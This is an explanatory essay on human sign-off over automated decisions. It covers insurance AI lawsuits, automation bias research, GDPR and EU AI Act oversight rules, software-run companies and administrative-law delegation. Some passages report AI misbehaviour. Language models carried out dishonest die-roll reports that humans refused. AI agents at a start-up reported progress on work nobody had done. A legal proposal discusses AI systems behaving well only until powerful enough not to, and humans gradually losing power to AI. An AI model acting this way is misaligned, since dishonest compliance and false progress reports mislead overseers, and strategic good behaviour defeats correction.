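The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a system that compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how much further care she will need, such as days in a nursing facility. The system does not itself refuse coverage. Patients and the estates of patients who died allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment, and that over 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. Even if that figure is right, it isn't the system's error rate, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

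The most serious allegations concern pressure on staff. The original complaint alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If that is true, a nurse with the full file, the training and the time could still have good reason to agree with the software.

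UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. Only some 122 doctors can refuse it, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still needs to stay. So even on the company's account, nH Predict's estimate can affect when a patient's care comes up for review, and a doctor's later decision can't undo that influence, even if it is entirely independent.

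In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions.

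The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether the designers of nH Predict meant it to replace doctors' decisions, on staff incentives, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. The order cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs the software, in 2019. The timing suggests that nH Predict contributed to the increase, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and these may also have contributed. The court postponed the question of whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

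In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue that all affected customers overpaid because their policies promised human review that they did not get. This is a clever way to put a price on the missing review, since nobody has to prove that each refusal was medically wrong. UnitedHealth wants to reply that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case will not be ready for trial until about December 2027. A similar suit against the insurer Humana partly survived a motion to dismiss in *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025).

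### California reserves refusals for clinicians

California already required a doctor or another qualified clinician to make any decision to refuse care on medical grounds, and the Cigna patients rely on that rule. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, expressly applies the principle to AI. A clinician, rather than the insurer's software, must decide whether to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the patient's history, circumstances and doctor's recommendation. Insurers also may not use a tool that bases its output solely on group data, which would rule out an estimate drawn only from similar patients.

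The law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't make insurers publish how often their clinicians overrule the software. An insurer that gave its doctors 1.2 seconds per claim would have trouble showing that they had considered each patient's history, but a patient would need the insurer's internal records to prove how little time the doctors had. The statute also leaves out many patients, because federal law governs the privately run Medicare plans in the UnitedHealth case and generally stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

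### Reviewers who try and still miss errors

More time would help reviewers, but it wouldn't be enough. People often accept a machine's advice even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system.

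| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists caught far more of the errors, but even the best group missed over half. If a lender's model wrongly refused 500 people a year, reviewers who caught errors as often as the inexperienced radiologists would correct 100 of those refusals and sign off on the other 400.

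Training in how to use AI doesn't remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of this training. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice, but for half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors who received the altered advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

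Human review seems no more reliable in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with and without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2025 that 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, making hiring and lending decisions in an experiment, followed discriminatory recommendations as readily as fair ones.

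The evidence on public officials is more mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, on decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. So people who seem to defer to machines may partly be deferring to advice of any kind.

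Deferring to the AI can also be sensible. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. People who were better than the AI gained from its help, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. As models improve, a reviewer who second-guesses every output will therefore do more harm than good in many jobs. Reviewers are most useful when they know something the software doesn't, such as that an applicant stopped working to have cancer treatment.

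### Approving a goal and not an act

Some managers never see individual outputs and only approve what the system should aim for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) uses 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants to test how this affects honesty. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

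Other participants let a machine report for them. About 75% of those who wrote explicit rules, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2", stayed honest, as did about half of those who chose example data for the machine to learn from. The rest turned a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without specifying the lie. Only 12% to 16% of them chose full honesty.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, language models mostly carried out fully dishonest ones, while most human assistants refused, even though they lost money by refusing. A company that replaces a clerk with a model therefore loses someone who might have refused a dishonest instruction.

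The stakes were small and the participants were volunteers, so the percentages won't carry over to a trading floor. But the pattern fits the earlier examples of the fund that rewarded its model for profit and the company that rewarded letters that got signatures. It also suggests that a company could easily improve sign-off by requiring the person who approves a system to list what it may and may not do, instead of approving a target. People cheat less when they have to state the cheating explicitly, and prosecutors would have a written record of what the person approved.

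### The person in the crumple zone

A weak sign-off can also hurt the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

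In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise Herzberg properly, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, and Uber had given her that job.

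The reviewer protects her employer from civil claims less than the metaphor implies. A company remains liable for its employees' careless reviews, so the rejected applicant can sue the retailer no matter who approved the rejection. The reviewer herself mainly risks dismissal, professional discipline and criminal charges, which are serious consequences for someone who could not have done the job properly in the time allowed.

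In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and their suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to proceed.

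The best evidence for human sign-off comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The gap was 9 points with staff making the decisions.

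These workers had information that Cigna's doctors allegedly lacked. They had heard the caller's account, could look up the family's records, and often knew things that the score left out. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to a system without saying what that person should do. The job might be to correct errors, to treat people with dignity, or to slow the process down, and each of these needs different support.

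The Allegheny results show that Green is too pessimistic about what reviewers can do, but he is still right to demand proof. An organisation can get that proof at little expense by adding known errors to the queue. American airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If a recruiter approves 19 of 20 planted mistakes, her employer knows that the sign-off isn't working. A low override rate alone can't show this, because the software may be good.

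### When European law treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the decision. The word "solely" gives companies an obvious reason to add a human reviewer. In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned companies against "fabricating" human involvement to avoid the rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

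When Uber dismissed drivers for alleged fraud, it said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated probabilities and that the bank had decided to refuse the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

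This is a good test because it depends on how people use a score rather than whose name is on the letter. If the retailer's recruiters nearly always reject anyone who scores below 70, the supplier's score may already be the decision, even though the recruiters sign off on the rejections. A rule that staff must stay within 1% of an estimate would probably have the same effect. But it is hard for applicants to prove their case, because they don't know how often recruiters depart from the score. The court also didn't say how often recruiters must do so before the score stops being the decision.

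Britain has loosened its version. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may make most significant decisions entirely by machine. They must tell the person affected, let her comment on and contest the decision, and have a human intervene if she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click still doesn't count as human review. The change is an improvement in that companies have less reason to stage a sham review. But the protection depends on people complaining, and Cigna expected only one patient in twenty to do that.

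The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's job more directly. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its outputs and stop it. Deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the Act sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. It generally requires two people to confirm a match separately, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces.

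These duties were due to start in August 2026. Like the Act's logging rules, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Until December 2027, a European employer that has one recruiter approve 400 rejections an evening doesn't breach the Act's oversight duties, though it may well be breaking the GDPR.

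## Companies run by software with no human in control

A court can at least question the recruiter who approves 400 rejections an evening. But a company could do without her, then without her managers, and finally without any human owner. American company lawyers have argued since 2014 about whether the law already allows a company with no human owner.

### A company whose last member leaves

The idea comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he imagined software that runs a network of vending machines. It takes payment in Bitcoin, so it doesn't need a bank account, and it pays people to install and refill the machines. To own property or sue a supplier, it would need a legal person to act through. Bayern proposed using an LLC with no members, meaning no owners.

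Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the computers and the rights in the software to the company.
4. She leaves, and the company has no members.

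A company run by software is still a legal person even though the software isn't, and nobody inside the company has the authority to overrule the software. The software can be simple, because the founder can arrange in advance for people to do what it can't. For example, a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, so the founder could hire a lawyer beforehand to defend any that arrive.

The fourth step is the controversial one because American LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members. The uniform act on which more than twenty states base their laws does so after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

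The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company without members would stop being an LLC. He also expected courts to reject the scheme as absurd. Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that several states already tolerate memberless LLCs for limited purposes. In Virginia, for example, a founder can create one before anybody has joined. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

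He also asks who would bring the challenge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that the company has no human behind it. They have suffered no legal wrong, and a court that dissolved the company would have to decide who gets the house.

Bayern's reading is plausible under the uniform act but weaker in New York, where the last member's representative has 180 days to continue the company and bring in a new member. Treating that as permission to have no members for ever would make a grace period permanent. Courts may also face a more sympathetic claimant than the neighbours, such as a supplier or an accident victim whom the company hasn't paid.

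### Two companies that own each other

A variant avoids the problem of having no members. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that puts the program in charge. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then leaves both. Each LLC's only member is now the other LLC, which is a legal person, so the rule on memberless companies doesn't apply. Corporate law stops corporations from voting their own shares through a subsidiary, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and neither LLC would need to vote anyway.

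A founder could get much the same result while keeping human members. Bayern describes an LLC with 1,000 members, scattered around the world and chosen largely at random, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them to vote no every time, so the members own the company but cannot change how it runs. This is Bayern's best argument, because a rule that every company must have a member would not restore human control.

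### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, describes European law as less accommodating. In Britain the most promising form is the limited liability partnership, whose members can be companies. Two corporate members could agree that the partnership will do whatever a program decides. If both then left at the same time, the partnership would not automatically dissolve. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and without members to sign its accounts it would eventually lose its place on the register. Keeping the two corporate members is safer, but each needs a human director if it is a British company.

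A German limited company, or GmbH, can lose its only member by accident, for instance by inheriting its own shares. Most German scholars think it can exist without members only until someone dissolves it, partly because nobody is left to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could now make them, but German law still requires a human managing director.

A Swiss foundation has no members, which suits an organization run by software, but it must have at least three human trustees and a purpose that benefits somebody, and a public authority supervises it permanently. An ordinary Swiss company needs a shareholder and a human director. The director could let software run the business, but she might be personally liable for the software's decisions as if she had made them. If the shareholder promised to cover her losses, she would be a director in name only, but she could still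 bear those losses if the shareholder were unable to pay.

### Competition for registration fees

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, took Bayern's idea as a warning. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that governments could not get rid of software-controlled companies even if most governments wanted to. A company can register almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and remain under the company law of the place where it registered. Governments such as Delaware's earn fees from registrations and attract companies by restricting them less. If a state banned software-controlled companies, they would register elsewhere and the state would lose the fees.

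Software can also spread the risk by copying itself into companies in several places. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of adopting a ban. If they decide independently, there is about a 65% chance that at least one won't adopt one.

He expects software-controlled companies to do best at crime. They have no human controller whom the state can imprison, they feel no sympathy for their victims, and they can replace themselves cheaply. Registering a company would give a criminal program an identity it could use to rent property and open bank accounts. Registration might also protect the founder. If she told the program only to maximise profit and then gave up control, prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended its crimes.

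Bayern sees less danger, because a program can already get the same legal powers from one willing human. LoPucki rightly replies that the police can threaten that human with prison, but he exaggerates how much depends on where a company is registered. A state can't rewrite the internal rules of a company registered elsewhere, but it can regulate what the company does on its territory, just as it requires insurance for every delivery van on its roads.

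LoPucki's concern about secrecy has held up better. He cites a team led by J.C. Sharman, which sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set companies up. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification. In 2018 he thought a bill that would have made American companies disclose their human owners had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but companies created in the United States have been exempt from it since March 2025, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes.

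LoPucki tested whether a Delaware corporation could do without human directors by registering one whose certificate gave it no board and put an LLC in charge. The state accepted the filing, but this is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a court might not uphold the arrangement.

### What American states allow and forbid

Some US states let LLCs use software in their management. Vermont lets an LLC arrange its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". A 2021 Wyoming law covers decentralised autonomous organisations, which are LLCs that run partly on smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain that carry out agreed rules automatically). Founders must state how far algorithms will manage the organisation. The smart contracts must be updatable, and the organisation dissolves if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. The update rule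 implies that somebody can still change the code, so the statute offers little support for a company that nobody can control.

By contrast, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for AI, in laws that also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment. As introduced in 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

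The bans on AI personhood largely don't cover Bayern's scheme, because the LLC is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. A ban on AI managers comes closer to covering it, but a founder could avoid the ban by naming a second company as manager and letting software direct that one, or by registering in another state.

### Businesses that AI already runs

The best-documented businesses run mainly by AI still have humans with authority over them. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock and set the prices, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The two companies ran the experiment, and each had human owners and directors. The model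 did not own the shop or hold any legal office.

The journalist Evan Ratliff described a more ambitious attempt in Wired in November 2025. AI agents held nearly all the posts at his start-up, HurumoAI, including chief executive, and sometimes reported progress on work that nobody had done. Ratliff, the founder, could switch them off. The title of chief executive gave the agent no legal powers of its own, so anyone with a complaint would have had to pursue Ratliff or the business.

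### Why a poor company takes too few precautions

Having a human owner is little help to an injured person if neither the owner nor the company can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The problem is older than AI, but it matters more when a company can operate with very little money because it needs no staff, buildings or machines.

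Suppose an AI system runs a drone delivery company with $1 million in assets. Each year there is a 2% risk of an accident that causes $50 million of harm. A precaution costing $200,000 a year would halve that risk.

| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss to the company | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

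The precaution gives society a net gain of $300,000 a year. But the company can't lose more than the $1 million it has, so it would spend $200,000 to save $10,000. If it skips the precaution and the accident happens, the victims recover at most 2% of their losses.

A company run by people has the same financial incentives, but its managers may also fear prison or disgrace, or not want to hurt anyone. Software will take such things into account only if its training or instructions lead it to.

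### Making someone able to pay

One remedy is to make the owner pay the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts may do this if, for example, the owner mixed the company's money with her own or used the company for fraud. The drone company's owner would find the precaution worthwhile only if she expected a court to make her pay the other $49 million in about 39% of accidents, and if she had the money.

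Courts probably don't pierce the veil very often. The law professor Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 reported American cases in 1991 and found that courts had done so in about 40% of them, but in only 31% of those about injuries and other civil wrongs. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had injured a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had only two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000, and its owner had divided his fleet among ten such companies. The state's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay, and left it to the legislature to require more insurance.

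Piercing the veil doesn't work against Bayern's memberless LLC, because it has no owner to hold liable. Its founder may still be liable. As Bayern points out, an LLC doesn't protect people from liability for their own wrongs, and carelessly releasing a dangerous system could be one. But according to LoPucki, the founder could itself be a company that hands over control and then dissolves.

Unlimited liability would make the precaution worthwhile for an owner who is rich enough, without any argument about fraud. If the owner is another company with no money, the victims are no better off, so liability would have to extend up the chain of owners until it reached someone who could pay.

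A minimum capital rule doesn't depend on finding an owner, but the minimum would have to be high. The precaution reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is worth $200,000 only to a company with at least $20 million to lose. Most start-ups couldn't raise that much, and a lower minimum would provide more money for compensation without changing the company's decision.

Compulsory insurance works better. A policy covering the whole $50 million would cost at least $1 million a year without the precaution, but could cost about half as much with it. With or without an owner, the company would save roughly $500,000 in premiums by spending $200,000 on the precaution. If it couldn't earn enough to pay for the insurance, that would be a good reason for it not to operate. The weakness is that the insurer has to estimate a risk with little history and check that the company takes the precaution.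 The law would also have to stop the company from operating if its cover lapsed, because a company with no owner has nobody to prosecute for being uninsured.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want to allow companies run by AI, but only if they have human owners. They begin with the example of a homeowner who lets an AI agent improve her internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from other suppliers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

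Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying who is behind an AI system's actions. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can be held responsible. "Thick" identity establishes which collection of AI systems acted as one agent with a coherent set of goals. They think the law needs both, because owners often can't predict or prevent what their agents do. Penalising the agent may then work better than penalising the owner, but a penalty deters only if it falls on the system whose goals led to the harm. In their analogy, Anna and Betty are identical twins. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour.

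One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of legal person that humans own and AI systems run. Its owners would have to identify themselves when they set it up, and a sale would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

An A-corp would act through digital certificates. The owner would give an AI manager a secret key, and only actions carrying the A-corp's certificate would count as its own. The manager could issue limited permissions to other systems, such as letting a copy of itself spend up to $100. A bank could check the permission without knowing whether today's agent is the same as yesterday's, and the records would show which permission was used. This goes further than an agent identifier. Because the law would recognise only the A-corp and not its agents, the A-corp could not deny an action by claiming that an agent had exceeded its role.

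The solution to thick identity is more speculative. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and they would hold both through A-corps. A manager would share control only with systems that have the same goals, because others might waste the money or get the A-corp sued. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. Each survivor would behave like a single agent and avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would drain its resources.

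Arbel and colleagues answer several objections. They reply to those who say AI systems are only tools that a system which adjusts its plans to other costs will also adjust them to legal penalties, whether or not it is conscious. They don't expect owners to create a separate A-corp for every agent, because each one would cost money to register and fund. They argue that requiring A-corp status for access to American markets and computing power could address LoPucki's worry that companies will move to the most lenient jurisdiction. They would give owners limited liability, both to encourage people to use A-corps and because penalising an owner who could not have prevented the harm deters nobody. If owners proved to be escaping liability too easily, Arbel and colleagues would make them pay more.

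The certificates would be useful even if the rest of the theory failed. But the argument about resources has a serious gap. Like the drone company, an A-corp with $1 million would be $190,000 a year better off on average if it skipped the precaution, so competition would favour careless A-corps over careful ones until an accident happened. Compulsory insurance would fill this gap. Arbel and colleagues instead rely on courts to pierce the veil when an A-corp has too little capital, but *Walkovszky* suggests they can't count on this.

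They also discuss the danger that an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to have to. Damages are a poor deterrent in that case, because the system expects that courts will be unable to enforce a judgment against it. They also consider the danger that humans gradually lose power to AI systems. The proposal may increase this danger, because an A-corp could use the assets it stands to lose in a lawsuit to gain influence.

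### A human-controlled company on top

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that AI systems run an operating company with a limited purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The humans could reverse the arrangement if it went wrong, and the holding company would bear the ultimate liability. Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

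Both proposals keep humans above the AI, but for different reasons. Arbel and colleagues want the law to influence AI systems directly, through what their companies stand to lose. Brensing wants to let humans and AI systems cooperate without first settling whether AI can be conscious. His proposal needs less new law, because holding companies already exist, and it gives people a clear way to replace the software or close the business.

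Placing a holding company above the operating company protects victims only if the holding company can pay. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts, so the holding company would have to guarantee them. If its only asset were its shares in the operating company, the guarantee would be worthless, because the accident that gave rise to the claims would also wipe out the value of those shares. A pilot project using a German GmbH would still need a human managing director, who would have to decide how much of the software's work to check.

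## Public bodies: who is allowed to decide

A company can leave most of its decisions to software because company law lets its owners arrange its affairs largely as they like. Public bodies have much less freedom. A tax office or grants agency generally has only the powers that legislation gives it, and legislation often gives those powers to the holder of a particular post, such as a minister or an agency's chairperson. If someone else makes the decision, it is ultra vires (beyond the legal powers of whoever made it), and a court can set it aside even if it was sensible.

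A contract often binds a company even when the manager who signed it exceeded her authority, because outsiders could reasonably believe she had it. Courts are far more reluctant to apply that rule to public bodies, since officials could then expand their own powers by pretending to have them. A person challenging a public body can therefore win by showing that the wrong person made the decision, even if they accept that the act was the body's own.

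### Ministers and their officials

Ministers cannot personally make every decision that legislation gives them. British law deals with this through the Carltona principle, named after *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War the government requisitioned a food company's factory. The company objected because a senior civil servant, rather than the minister, had considered the matter and signed the letter. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision was constitutionally the minister's own. Lord Greene reasoned that the minister answered to Parliament for what his officials did, and would have to answer there if he gave important work to someone too junior.

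The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The detention had been unlawful from the start because the legislation required the secretary of state to consider the detention order personally, and a junior minister had done so instead.

The Carltona principle fits software badly because it depends on a chain of responsibility from civil servant to minister to Parliament, and a program is not a civil servant. A department could argue that the program is only a tool of the official who runs it. That argument is convincing when the program calculates a pension, but much less so when it decides whether a family's hardship is "exceptional".

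Parliament has avoided this problem for welfare benefits. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the secretary of state's decisions if one of the secretary of state's officers is responsible for its operation. The section would hardly have been necessary if Carltona clearly covered computers.

Bodies outside central government usually can't rely on Carltona. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager had suspended dockers during a dispute. The suspensions were void because legislation had given the power to discipline dockers to a board, which could not pass it on. The Local Government Act 1972 allows English councils to delegate to committees, officers and other councils, a list that does not include software.

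### The one who decides must hear

The American rule comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The secretary of agriculture had set the fees that traders could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The law entitled the traders to a full hearing, and they alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading their evidence and arguments. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could take, sift and analyse the evidence without the secretary present, as long as he considered it before deciding.

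Under that rule, an official may use a model to summarise a long file, much as the secretary could use his staff. She breaks the rule if she signs the model's recommendation without considering the evidence.

It is hard to prove that she did so. When the stockyards case returned to the lower court, lawyers questioned the secretary at length about how he had studied the record. The Supreme Court disapproved in 1941, comparing this to questioning a judge about how he had reached his judgment. American courts also presume that officials have done their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. To question an official about her reasoning, a challenger normally needs to make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

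The law requires the official to consider the evidence but usually assumes that she did. Software can weaken that assumption because it often records when she opened a file and when she approved the result, though anyone challenging the decision has to get those records first.

### Handing the decision to outsiders

American courts are stricter when an agency passes its power to someone outside it. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to decide which parts of established telephone companies' networks must be shared with competitors, and the commission left much of that decision to state regulators. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may normally delegate to its own staff but needs clear permission from Congress to delegate to outsiders, because delegating to outsiders makes it harder to tell who is accountable.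 Outsiders may gather facts and give advice, but an agency can't escape the rule by calling an outsider's decision "advice" and rubber-stamping it.

The Supreme Court was more permissive in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company estimates how much telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Its estimates take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days, and the challengers complained that the commission simply approved them. The court upheld the arrangement because the commission kept the final say.

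In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister had the final say, but his policy was to refuse permission whenever the agriculture minister objected, so he refused. An English court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

*Lavender* is the most useful of these cases for software. Suppose a housing officer's policy is to refuse emergency accommodation to anyone whom a supplier's model scores below 40. She has the legal power to decide and signs each refusal, but she never departs from the score. Under *Lavender*, an applicant could argue that the officer had given up her power to the people who built the model. Her position would be stronger if she sometimes departed from the score and could say why. It would also be stronger if her council had chosen the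 threshold itself, since a public body may adopt a policy as long as it remains willing to consider exceptions.

### Australia treats the output as an official's decision

Legislation can remove the doubt about authority. Australian statutes on social security and migration, among others, let a minister or department head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treat those decisions as that person's own. Someone who is refused by a program then has a decision to challenge and an official who must defend it. The Migration Act also lets the minister replace the result of a malfunctioning program, but only with a decision more favourable to the applicant.

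A deeming provision settles whose decision it was, but doesn't require anyone to consider the matter. Some powers require the official to weigh particular facts or be satisfied that something is true, and it is hard to say what the official considered if a trained model made the whole assessment. In 2004 an Australian government advisory body, the Administrative Review Council, recommended that systems decide on their own only where the law leaves no discretion. The deeming provisions generally don't impose that limit. They usually require the program to be under the official's control, which is easier to show for rules the official's department wrote than for a model that a supplier can update overnight.

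*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without a deeming provision. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, a letter agreeing to accept about A$839,000, including interest charges, if he paid by the end of January. He paid on time, but the office later demanded more interest. An officer had typed some details into a system that generated the letter from a template. The officer had not checked the wording before the letter went out and had never decided to waive the interest.

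The Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter, so there was no decision to waive the interest, and the office could demand it. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change because "technology has altered how decisions are in fact made", and that some decisions now involve no human thought. He also thought that an official who issues something in the form of a decision should not be able to disown it later because of what she was or wasn't thinking.

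Kerr was right about letters that an agency sends on purpose through a system it chose. Otherwise, an agency could keep the automated letters that suit it and disown the rest, and a person whom a system refuses might even have no decision to challenge. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for what its chatbot told him, and it is odd that a tax office can more easily disown a letter on its own letterhead.

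The majority's concern was also reasonable, since the government could otherwise lose public money through a template error, without any official having agreed to give it up. The ruling may also be narrow, because the tax office had not set up the system to decide who should pay interest. A court could still reach a different result for the output of a system built to make decisions.

### Germany and France restrict what software may decide

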